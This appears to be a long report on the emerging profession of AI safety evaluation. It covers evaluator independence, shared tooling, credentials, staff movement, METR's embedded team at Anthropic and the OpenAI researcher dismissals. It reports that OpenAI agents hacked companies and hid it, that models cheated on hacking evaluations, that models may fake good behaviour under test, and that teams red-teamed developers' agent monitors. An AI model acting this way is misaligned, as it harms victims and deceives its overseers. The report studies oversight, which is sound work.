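The study included only one academic, so it cannot establish a general difference between industry and academia. The interviewees' benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and well-being, not the hacking or sabotage that AISI and METR test for. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional network and social media, and warned that participants may have wanted to appear competent. If so, their admissions about neglected benchmarks are more believable, because those admissions do not flatter them.

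### The charge that evaluators and developers think alike

Some critics believe the groups already have too much in common. The background to this criticism is the AI safety community that formed before government institutes existed, which Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into one epistemic community, in which moral convictions and claims to knowledge reinforced each other. They traced this through online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Members had spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

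Their work explains why a tester at METR might share friends, reading and moral concerns with one at Anthropic. It cannot show how closely testers in the three groups agree in 2026, because the field has since taken in government security specialists and commercial auditors, who may never have belonged to that community.

Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026) claim that evaluators and company staff are already socially entangled and think alike. An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI makes a similar argument at length in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. The adviser argues that independence depends on structure, not on any individual's honesty. On this view, evaluators need a different culture from developers because a shared one would lead them to worry about the same failures and run the same tests. Their social circles should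 not overlap too much, or evaluators will want their findings to look reasonable to friends at the companies. Evaluators should also build their careers outside the companies, or they will lose jobs for criticizing them.

The ControlAI adviser's essay relies largely on evidence about who has worked where. For example, METR's chief executive came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and AISI's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team. The former head of safety at the American government institute had been a housemate of Anthropic's chief executive. Such contact could plausibly lead to cultural capture, but the essay's examples don't show what anyone believes or that the contact changed any test result.

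The adviser has stronger evidence on access. Unnamed insiders said they could not publicly criticise developers without losing access to models. METR's chief executive had also said in an interview that METR's work up to then was not meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to raise an alarm. Outsiders cannot check the insiders' account, but the chief executive's statement went against METR's own interest. That statement describes an earlier period, and METR has since reported more editorial independence and published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report.

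Commenters who replied to the essay did not identify themselves as evaluators. One argued that financial regulators also move between government and Wall Street because expertise is rare, and that critics should point to specific bad decisions rather than infer harm from associations. The same commenter thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism. Another defended evaluators on the grounds that lawmakers could more easily require testing if capable testers already existed. The new audit law in Illinois gives this argument some support, but it does not resolve the worry about friendships.

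Evaluators' own statements only partly answer the charge that they lack independence. AISI calls itself an independent evaluator. Apollo Research (2026) acknowledges that companies give outside testers access before release voluntarily, and cites this in arguing for more rigorous testing. Adan and colleagues, in assessing African evaluation projects, rated a team's independence as high only if it controlled the design, execution and publication of its tests, limited only by resources. They rated it as partial if the team controlled design and publication but relied on infrastructure someone else could withdraw. METR and AISI would struggle to score above partial for tests of unreleased models, even if their staff thought very differently from Anthropic's.

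Cases where an evaluator and a developer reach the same debatable conclusion provide better evidence on whether they think alike. Developers sometimes argue that a model probably has no dangerous tendencies because their assessment would have found them. Anthropic used this argument for Claude Mythos Preview, with only moderate confidence. An article from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reports that METR appears broadly to agree that current assessments of the most advanced models are reliable, but is less certain than the companies. The article's author considers them less reliable than developers claim. METR and Anthropic may agree because they have examined similar evidence or because they share an assumption that the author rejects, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. METR's greater doubt is evidence against the simplest claim, that evaluators just repeat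 what developers believe.

Kalkar and colleagues suspect a shared blind spot about what to test. They argue that plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect everyday harms from AI in use, for example in screening job applicants. They fear what they call industry and ideological capture, in which evaluation serves a narrow purpose that suits developers. The ControlAI adviser makes almost the opposite complaint, that evaluators say too little about extinction, and reports that a search for the word on AISI's website found nothing. Both criticisms could be fair, because evaluators might adopt developers' sense of what is testable and so neglect both ordinary harms and the risk of extinction. Both critics also have interests of their own. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that would benefit from a wider market for evaluation,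 and the adviser invites funders of evaluations to consider ControlAI instead.

### Shared methods and shared loyalty

Testers can agree on all 27 practices without feeling any loyalty to their occupation, and the interviews were not designed to measure loyalty. Groves and colleagues asked what assurance is for, what an outside profession could contribute and what would make it work. Li and colleagues focused on how people use and maintain benchmarks. Participants in both studies described their work and opinions, but neither study was designed to test what they would do if the demands of their employer and their profession conflicted.

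Researchers also sometimes endorse practices they don't follow. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. An author can admit a limitation in a paragraph, while independent checking takes another team's time and may prove the author wrong.

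None of the ten papers cited an independent check, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing one runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie coded the papers alone and was arguing for a new code of conduct, though he had registered the method in advance and is preparing a larger study with a second coder. Someone may also have checked a result after publication, too late for the paper to mention it. Because Navaie grouped the papers by subject, not by the authors' employer, the results cannot show whether developers, evaluators and government testers differ in how often they seek outside checks.

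A survey could better measure professional identity by drawing people at random from staff lists at developers, independent evaluators and government institutes, and giving them all the same difficult cases. It might ask what a tester should do when a manager wants to leave a failed test out of a report, or when a friend at another organisation has overstated a result. If people's answers depended little on where they worked, and most put the duty to report above the wishes of an employer or friend, that would be evidence of a shared professional culture. Testers might overstate their own courage, so the survey should also ask what they think their colleagues would do.

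## Courses, credentials, common tools and staff movement in AI so far

The International Programme on AI Evaluation, one of the first academic courses in the field, ran from February to May 2026. It chose 40 people from more than 600 applicants. The 150-hour course was taught mostly online and ended with a week in Valencia, Spain. It offered a diploma worth 15 European study credits (a quarter of a year's full-time study) from ValgrAI, a Valencian graduate school and research network.

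The organisers of the AI Evaluation Programme wanted to relieve a shortage of expert evaluators at leading developers and government institutes. The course's ten modules ranged from metrics and experimental design to red-teaming, interpretability and regulation, and each included a small project. Teams then carried out an original evaluation with a mentor's help. Speakers came from developers, evaluators and government bodies, including Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, AISI and the EU AI Office. *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) describes the course from the perspective of a doctoral student who took it.

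The three groups were more clearly mixed among the teachers than among the students. The course was meant mainly for graduate students and people likely to make decisions about AI, including researchers already on safety teams. Mason-Williams describes his cohort as researchers and practitioners from around the world but does not say who employed them. The course therefore gave people entering the field a common grounding, which is different from having testers at Anthropic and METR work through the same hard cases together.

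Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the whole programme. The course therefore did not depend on developers' money, but one funder has a large say in whether it runs for a second year. The organisers hope to turn the pilot into the field's first master's degree. They also think decision-makers would take an academic credential more seriously than the existing bootcamps, online courses and mentored research programmes.

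Nobody can yet say whether the course produced better testers. Mason-Williams reports that it made him think harder about whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, but gives no figures on the fellows' later work. Even a good employment record would be hard to interpret, because the organisers turned away more than nine in ten applicants and those they accepted would probably have done well anyway. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

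### Common software

Many more testers have used the same software than have taken a course together. AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for building and running evaluations, in May 2024. Testers use it to give a model multi-step tasks, score the results and keep a detailed log. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI says more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code by June 2026.

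Apollo Research tried Inspect, AISI's evaluation toolkit, for three months, then abandoned its own evaluation software and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built a platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. Other governments also use it. AISI says companies use it too, but the users it names are evaluators, so there is better evidence of shared habits among evaluators and government testers than between those groups and developers.

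People can learn professional habits from shared software as well as from courses. A tester who uses Inspect's standard logs records a run in a form that someone at another organisation can read and use to repeat it. New staff learn what a proper record looks like by producing one. In June 2026, AISI added its Engineering Playbook, which documents the methods and infrastructure around the tests. It covers how to isolate a dangerous model, manage and audit API calls to model providers, and run very large open models on a supercomputer. AISI had found that every serious team was building this infrastructure from scratch.

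Shared software can also spread mistakes. Suppose a ready-made hacking test leaves the solution in a file the model can open. Every organisation that runs the test will then overestimate the model's skill, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This is a realistic danger, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. With hundreds of contributors, someone is more likely to notice such a fault, but until then all users will make almost the same error. Testers could guard against this by occasionally repeating an important result with different software, such as Singapore's Moonshot, or with tasks they had written themselves.

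Developers also learn from public tests what to train for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates this problem with six model providers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator and 51 groups of consumers. Keeping test questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. The simulation uses simplified assumptions and was built to suggest hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do.

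Testers can share methods while keeping the questions secret. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons administers privately, with reserve questions to swap in. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described an arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A professional culture among testers would need some duty to keep the questions secret, even from former colleagues at a developer.

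### Joint tests and written guidance

Two teams that test a model together have to agree on the tasks, the settings and what counts as success. AISI and its American counterpart did this when they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and they published the results in November and December 2024. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. They also co-wrote a paper on how to analyse evaluation logs.

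The international network of government institutes has tried to turn this kind of experience into common rules. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, with representatives of industry and civil society, as they completed their first guidance document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members hoped their agreement would make evaluations easier to compare.

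The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is detailed enough to teach from. Part of it covers elicitation, which means finding the prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. A tester who tries many prompts on a set of questions and then reports the best score on those same questions will overstate the model's ability. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. With 100 questions, a tester might explore freely with 3, use 75 to refine the prompts, and keep 22 unseen until the final run.

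The rules on comparing models leave more to testers' judgement. Testers should always score different models' answers in the same way, but they need not use the same prompts. They should keep a prompt constant if they want to know how well it works, but may need a different prompt for each model if they want to know what each is capable of. Testers at two organisations could follow the guidance carefully and still get different scores, though their records should allow them to find out why. The network also asks testers to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample, and to report when a model remarks that it is being tested.

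The guidance covers ready-made automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It leaves out much of the most contentious work, including red-teaming, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. It also offers no advice on interpreting results. It would therefore not have settled Anthropic's disputes over the pace of its AI research or over why newer models behaved better. The network next plans to cover AI agents, which were involved in both disputes.

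Government testers have also started advising developers on how to work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI set out the technical practices it considered most urgent for developers and how it would help the industry to develop them. Developers have far more experience in this area than any government. Working out the practices together might give both sides a common standard, but AISI would later find it awkward to criticise a practice it had helped to develop.

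Four days later, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of powerful AI agents. One of the agencies was CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that members of a consortium run by NIST contributed feedback. NIST had earlier invited more organisations to join this consortium, which has task groups on measurement and evaluation.

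The American practices give developers and testers a common definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, count as instructed. Without such a rule, one organisation might record an agent's escape as misbehaviour and another might record it as a successful attack. The agencies also defined near-misses and asked organisations to share information about both incidents and near-misses.

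### A standard for the terms of a test

The standards so far concern methods, but AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, deals with relations between evaluators and developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that it covers recusal and pay that depends on the outcome, as well as access to the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several organisations have adopted it voluntarily and that it lists questions about the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest.

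SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, answered these questions after it examined OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it received only four. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but readers of its assessment now know how rushed it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. If all evaluators had a professional obligation to disclose such constraints, a developer would find it harder to punish one of them for doing so.

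METR has similarly disclosed that it works in a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It also acknowledged that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies that make them. These social ties already provide much of the contact that joint training would create, though without a curriculum or any rules beyond METR's own.

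Developers acknowledge the lack of common standards too. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, notes that outside assessors often design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Its members also want different things from outside assessments, and a standard written only by evaluators would not resolve that.

### Proposals for a recognised profession

Adopting AEF-1 or using Inspect does not give testers a professional credential. Kalkar and colleagues stated in November 2026 that there were no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. They proposed a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on one in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. That association also offers a privacy credential that holders must renew every two years. Two years may be too long in AI testing, where methods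 for evaluating agents already differ from those for earlier models.

Another proposal is for evaluators to take proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use. Where feasible, organisers would mix the test cases into ordinary work so that evaluators would not know which cases were tests. In AI, an accredited body might add transcripts with known faults to a batch awaiting review, then count how many each reviewer reported. This would measure how reviewers perform in their ordinary work, including how well they recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Disguising a whole model would be harder, since evaluators usually know which company's system they are testing.

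A certified tester may still apply a poor method. Kalkar and colleagues therefore separate the competence of evaluators from the validity of their methods, and want other institutions to study whether each method supports the claims people base on it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. An exam written now could give official approval to techniques that later prove worthless, and people who had worked to pass it would have an interest in defending them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest introducing requirements in stages, starting with those that examiners can already check, such as technical knowledge and sound record-keeping.

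Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* focuses more on discipline. The non-profit recommends public registers of members, routes for complaints and whistleblowing, peer review, and published penalties, including removal from the register. It would also require assurers to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers are ready to offer it. These measures would add the enforcement that networks of friends lack. But removal from a register only matters if clients or the law require membership, and developers can currently hire any assurer they like.

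The British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It planned to bring together a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. These would lay the groundwork for a possible certification or registration scheme, but the roadmap did not itself create a credential.

American states have gone further in law, though they mostly recognise organisations rather than individuals. California's scheme for designating independent verification organisations has a deadline of 2028, and a companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has started a pilot that can select up to five organisations. A common career track needs credentials that people can take with them, but an organisation's designation stays with the organisation when an employee leaves for AISI or OpenAI.

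| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ValgrAI diploma | Exists, with 40 places in the first year | Individuals who complete the course |
| AEF-1 | Exists, voluntary | The terms of particular evaluations |
| California designation | Enacted, deadline 2028 | Organisations |
| California register | Enacted, deadline 2029 | AI auditors |
| Certified Evaluation Professional | Proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Individual evaluators |
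| Public registers and disciplinary procedures | Recommended by Partnership on AI | Members of professional bodies |
| British code of ethics and skills framework | Planned in the 2025 roadmap | Assurance providers |

Two federal proposals would give the American government more control over who can evaluate AI models. A June 2026 draft would make CAISI the main body licensing organisations to assess the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. A bill introduced in July would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body deciding who qualifies should not conduct evaluations itself. CAISI already conducts evaluations, so it would do both under the June draft.

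### People who have changed sides

Experienced people have moved between the groups without a common career track. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher and founded the organisation that became METR. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside it.

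Miles Brundage followed a similar route, leading policy research and work on readiness for advanced AI at OpenAI. According to MINT Lab, in January 2026 he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing, with *Frontier AI Auditing* as its founding framework. So many of the estimates and proposals in the debate over independent testing come from a group led by a former OpenAI manager. He knows what a developer could show an auditor, but his career also exemplifies the overlap that critics complain about.

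AISI hired people from AI developers from the start. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to be AISI's chief scientist, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. In February 2024, AISI reported that it had hired leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Without these recruits, a new government body would have found it very hard to test unreleased models within a year.

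People have also moved from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead work on socially beneficial uses of its models. Paul Christiano has worked both in government and at a developer, and Barnes's project began at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit Christiano now leads.

An AI developer can also buy all or part of an evaluation organisation, as well as hire its staff. In early 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, announced that its research lab would be the American institute's first independent model evaluator. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale, and Summer Yue, who had been Scale's director of research, later went to work on alignment at Meta. A rule that applied only to individuals' job changes would not have covered the purchase.

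People moved in every direction in these cases, but it is unclear how often each kind of move happens, because the press covers founders and directors and may not report a junior tester leaving METR for a developer. The best-documented moves are from developers to outside bodies. People who make this move bring expertise and friendships, but the hope of a job with a developer is a problem mainly among people at outside bodies who might move to one. Barnes's account suggests that some people leave developers because they are dissatisfied, which would make them less likely than the average employee to be lenient.

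Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, thinks such overlap is hard to avoid. He told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. That is a good argument against excluding everyone who has worked for a developer, but it does not show that a former employee should assess that developer's next model.

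### The lack of planned exchanges

All these people changed jobs rather than going on a rotation with a post waiting at their original employer. When Barnes left OpenAI, METR gained her knowledge of how a developer worked in 2022, but that knowledge is now dated. A tester on a six-month rotation would return with current knowledge, and the host would learn how an outsider saw its work. AI testing has little experience of such arrangements apart from METR's placement at Anthropic.

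The April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes was meant to allow joint tests, shared research, shared access to models and, in AISI's summary, "expert talent transfers". Joint tests followed within eight months. But AISI's list of updates up to late October 2026, which covers its joint tests and partnerships in some detail, does not mention any staff transfers. Short or informal visits may have taken place without an announcement, but there is no public evidence that the two institutes ever set up a regular staff exchange.

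Relations between the two governments have since become less settled. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. A British tester seconded to Washington at that time might have had to help examine a model withheld from colleagues in London. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the American government, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

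AISI has found joint projects with developers easier to set up than staff rotations. It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on corrupted training data, and has attacked leading developers' internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses. Participants learn one another's methods without leaving their employers. Joint projects are also cheaper for small organisations, but they give outsiders a narrower view of how a developer makes decisions.

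The US Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year posts in federal agencies. It aims to modernise government technology, not to test AI models. Partner companies, which include AI developers, can nominate managers for temporary service and have agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards. If testers were recruited this way, the prospect of a job with a partner company would need separate safeguards.

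Civil service procedures can also make it harder to build a career across all three groups. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how rigid promotion structures frustrate specialists in Britain. Recruiters who cannot see candidates' names, or who must score everyone in the same way, may overlook unusual technical talent. AISI has responded by piloting quicker approvals for specialist hires. A credential that all three groups trusted might help a standard hiring panel recognise the value of two years at METR, but for now panels have to judge that experience themselves.

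## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In October 2026 six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with nearly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk staff. METR still employs them, as in a secondment, but they are there to check Anthropic's work rather than contribute to it. People in this position are usually called embedded evaluators. Because they spend their working days among a developer's staff, both shared habits and cultural capture should appear early among them.

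### From short visits to a permanent team

METR had much less access when it began working with developers. Its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, and nobody formally expected the results to affect release decisions. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to regard either model as audited.

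By early 2026 METR had far more access. For its Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

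Short projects and reviews of written reports can quickly go out of date. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in May. By then, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

The case for permanent outside evaluators at AI companies grew stronger that summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked into several companies and tried to hide what they had done. The most serious attack was on the software company Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident.

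On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the development of more capable models. His two reasons were this incident and AI's growing ability to help build its own successors. He proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei considered this access key to verifying any promise to slow down, since rivals cannot see from outside whether a company is keeping its promise. Anthropic immediately committed to providing it, and he called on governments to require the same of other developers.

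Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

The White House then obtained a broader but looser promise. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of safeguards. A company should control and monitor its models, and both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check that the controls work. A board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

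The board committee is useful because it lets outside evaluators report to someone other than the managers whose work they examine. But a company could apparently satisfy the accord with an occasional outside review instead of a permanent team. The accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies instead agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If those meetings produce the field's common standards, developers will have had the largest role in writing them. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding.

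In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Until such a law exists, a developer can decide which evaluators to admit and on what terms.

### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic described its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six evaluators have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This encouragement may matter as much as the access itself, because a newcomer who can open thousands of documents still needs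 someone to explain which ones are important.

The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The company worries that architectural details could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could limit the evaluation, because architecture partly determines whether a model reasons in readable text, which is much easier to monitor than internal states that people cannot read.

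METR can publish its views on the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove passages only if they fall within narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can object publicly without revealing what was removed.

In return, the six evaluators must follow binding agreements and keep their work separate from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see that work. The separation reduces the risk of leaks, but it cuts the team off from the colleagues best placed to notice if its members adopted Anthropic's outlook. METR can also learn less from the placement than an employer normally learns from a secondment, because the six cannot freely share what they have seen with colleagues.

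Anthropic plans to offer other evaluators less. It is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator known to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

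SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that had four days to examine OpenAI's Astra model, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic in the meantime. An evaluator that wrote a harsh first review might never learn whether this had delayed the expansion of its access and rights.

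Anthropic set four requirements for its evaluators. They need specialist expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behaviour during a test. They must be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. They also need access that includes training and safeguards, and freedom to publish, which SecureBio's current terms do not include. METR comes closer to meeting all four requirements, although it relies on Anthropic for access to unreleased models, which is arguably a form of operational dependence.

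Financial independence is a harder question for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In September Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Its planned work includes adversarial testing and assessing whether models behave as intended. Accenture and Anthropic have also each committed at least US$1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but Faculty might have to judge safeguards in which its parent company had invested heavily. Some critics compare private evaluators to accounting firms, which have had trouble with conflicts of interest, and want governments to regulate developers instead.

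Faculty's tier is unclear. Anthropic said only that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

METR's team may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that evaluators with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and that a team reading risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests would inevitably leave something unexamined. In security audits of large organisations, he had seen auditors make real discoveries wherever they had time to look, while everyone treated the rest as safe. Krell wanted Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models became more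 capable. Other security specialists in the same article welcomed the arrangement, and one hoped it would become standard.

METR would find expansion difficult. By the January estimate of 21 to 50 staff, the six are 12% to 29% of the organisation. Equivalent teams at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would need 24 people, around half of METR even at the top of that range. METR has probably grown since, but it also needs staff for its other work, and the separation rules would stop staff outside the teams from helping them much.

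### Who decides what evaluators can publish

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have softened, according to one person quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

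The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and established a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

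Developers have secrets to protect. An evaluator who had seen how Anthropic trained its latest model could save a competitor months of work, even by accident. METR also had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

A trade secret may also be the best evidence of a risk. If Anthropic found a much faster way to train models, its competitors would want to know the method, and the public would have an interest in knowing how soon more dangerous models could arrive. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap often caused arguments and redactions. One contract that Reuters saw required an evaluator to get the developer's consent before publishing confidential information. If the developer also decides what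 counts as confidential, such a clause can give it something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

The negotiators considered having a developer's employees watch embedded evaluators as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Constant observation would make it harder for staff to speak candidly to the evaluators. The ban would be less intrusive, but it would prevent evaluators from directly comparing two companies' practices. Such comparisons are one of the main ways rotations could spread good habits.

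On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help employees raise doubts they would not express in front of a manager. Prompt publication matters because a company can weaken a report by delaying it until after the model's release.

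### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its inquiry.

Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking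 too much to outside safety organisations, and denied the implication that he had shared intellectual property. Wang thought the dismissals would discourage other employees from raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company says their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. He adds that most outside commentators believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI had not commented. Those commentators had not seen the messages or the policies, so their opinions carry little weight, and the public statements do not establish who is right.

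Even so, the dispute shows that members of a shared profession will sometimes have conflicting duties. Someone in Korbak's position has to help an outside investigator understand what went wrong and also protect the employer's secrets. OpenAI and its former employees disagree about where the limits lay. Evaluators and developers could reduce the risk of conflict by agreeing in writing beforehand what a contact person may disclose and who decides doubtful cases. A common professional code could then protect employees who followed the rules and make it easier to recognise those who did not.

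The dismissals could damage trust whatever the reason for them. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said events around their departure had made former colleagues afraid. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and external ones. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. But an employee who is unsure why a colleague was dismissed may decide it is safest to say little to an evaluator, even one who works in the same office.

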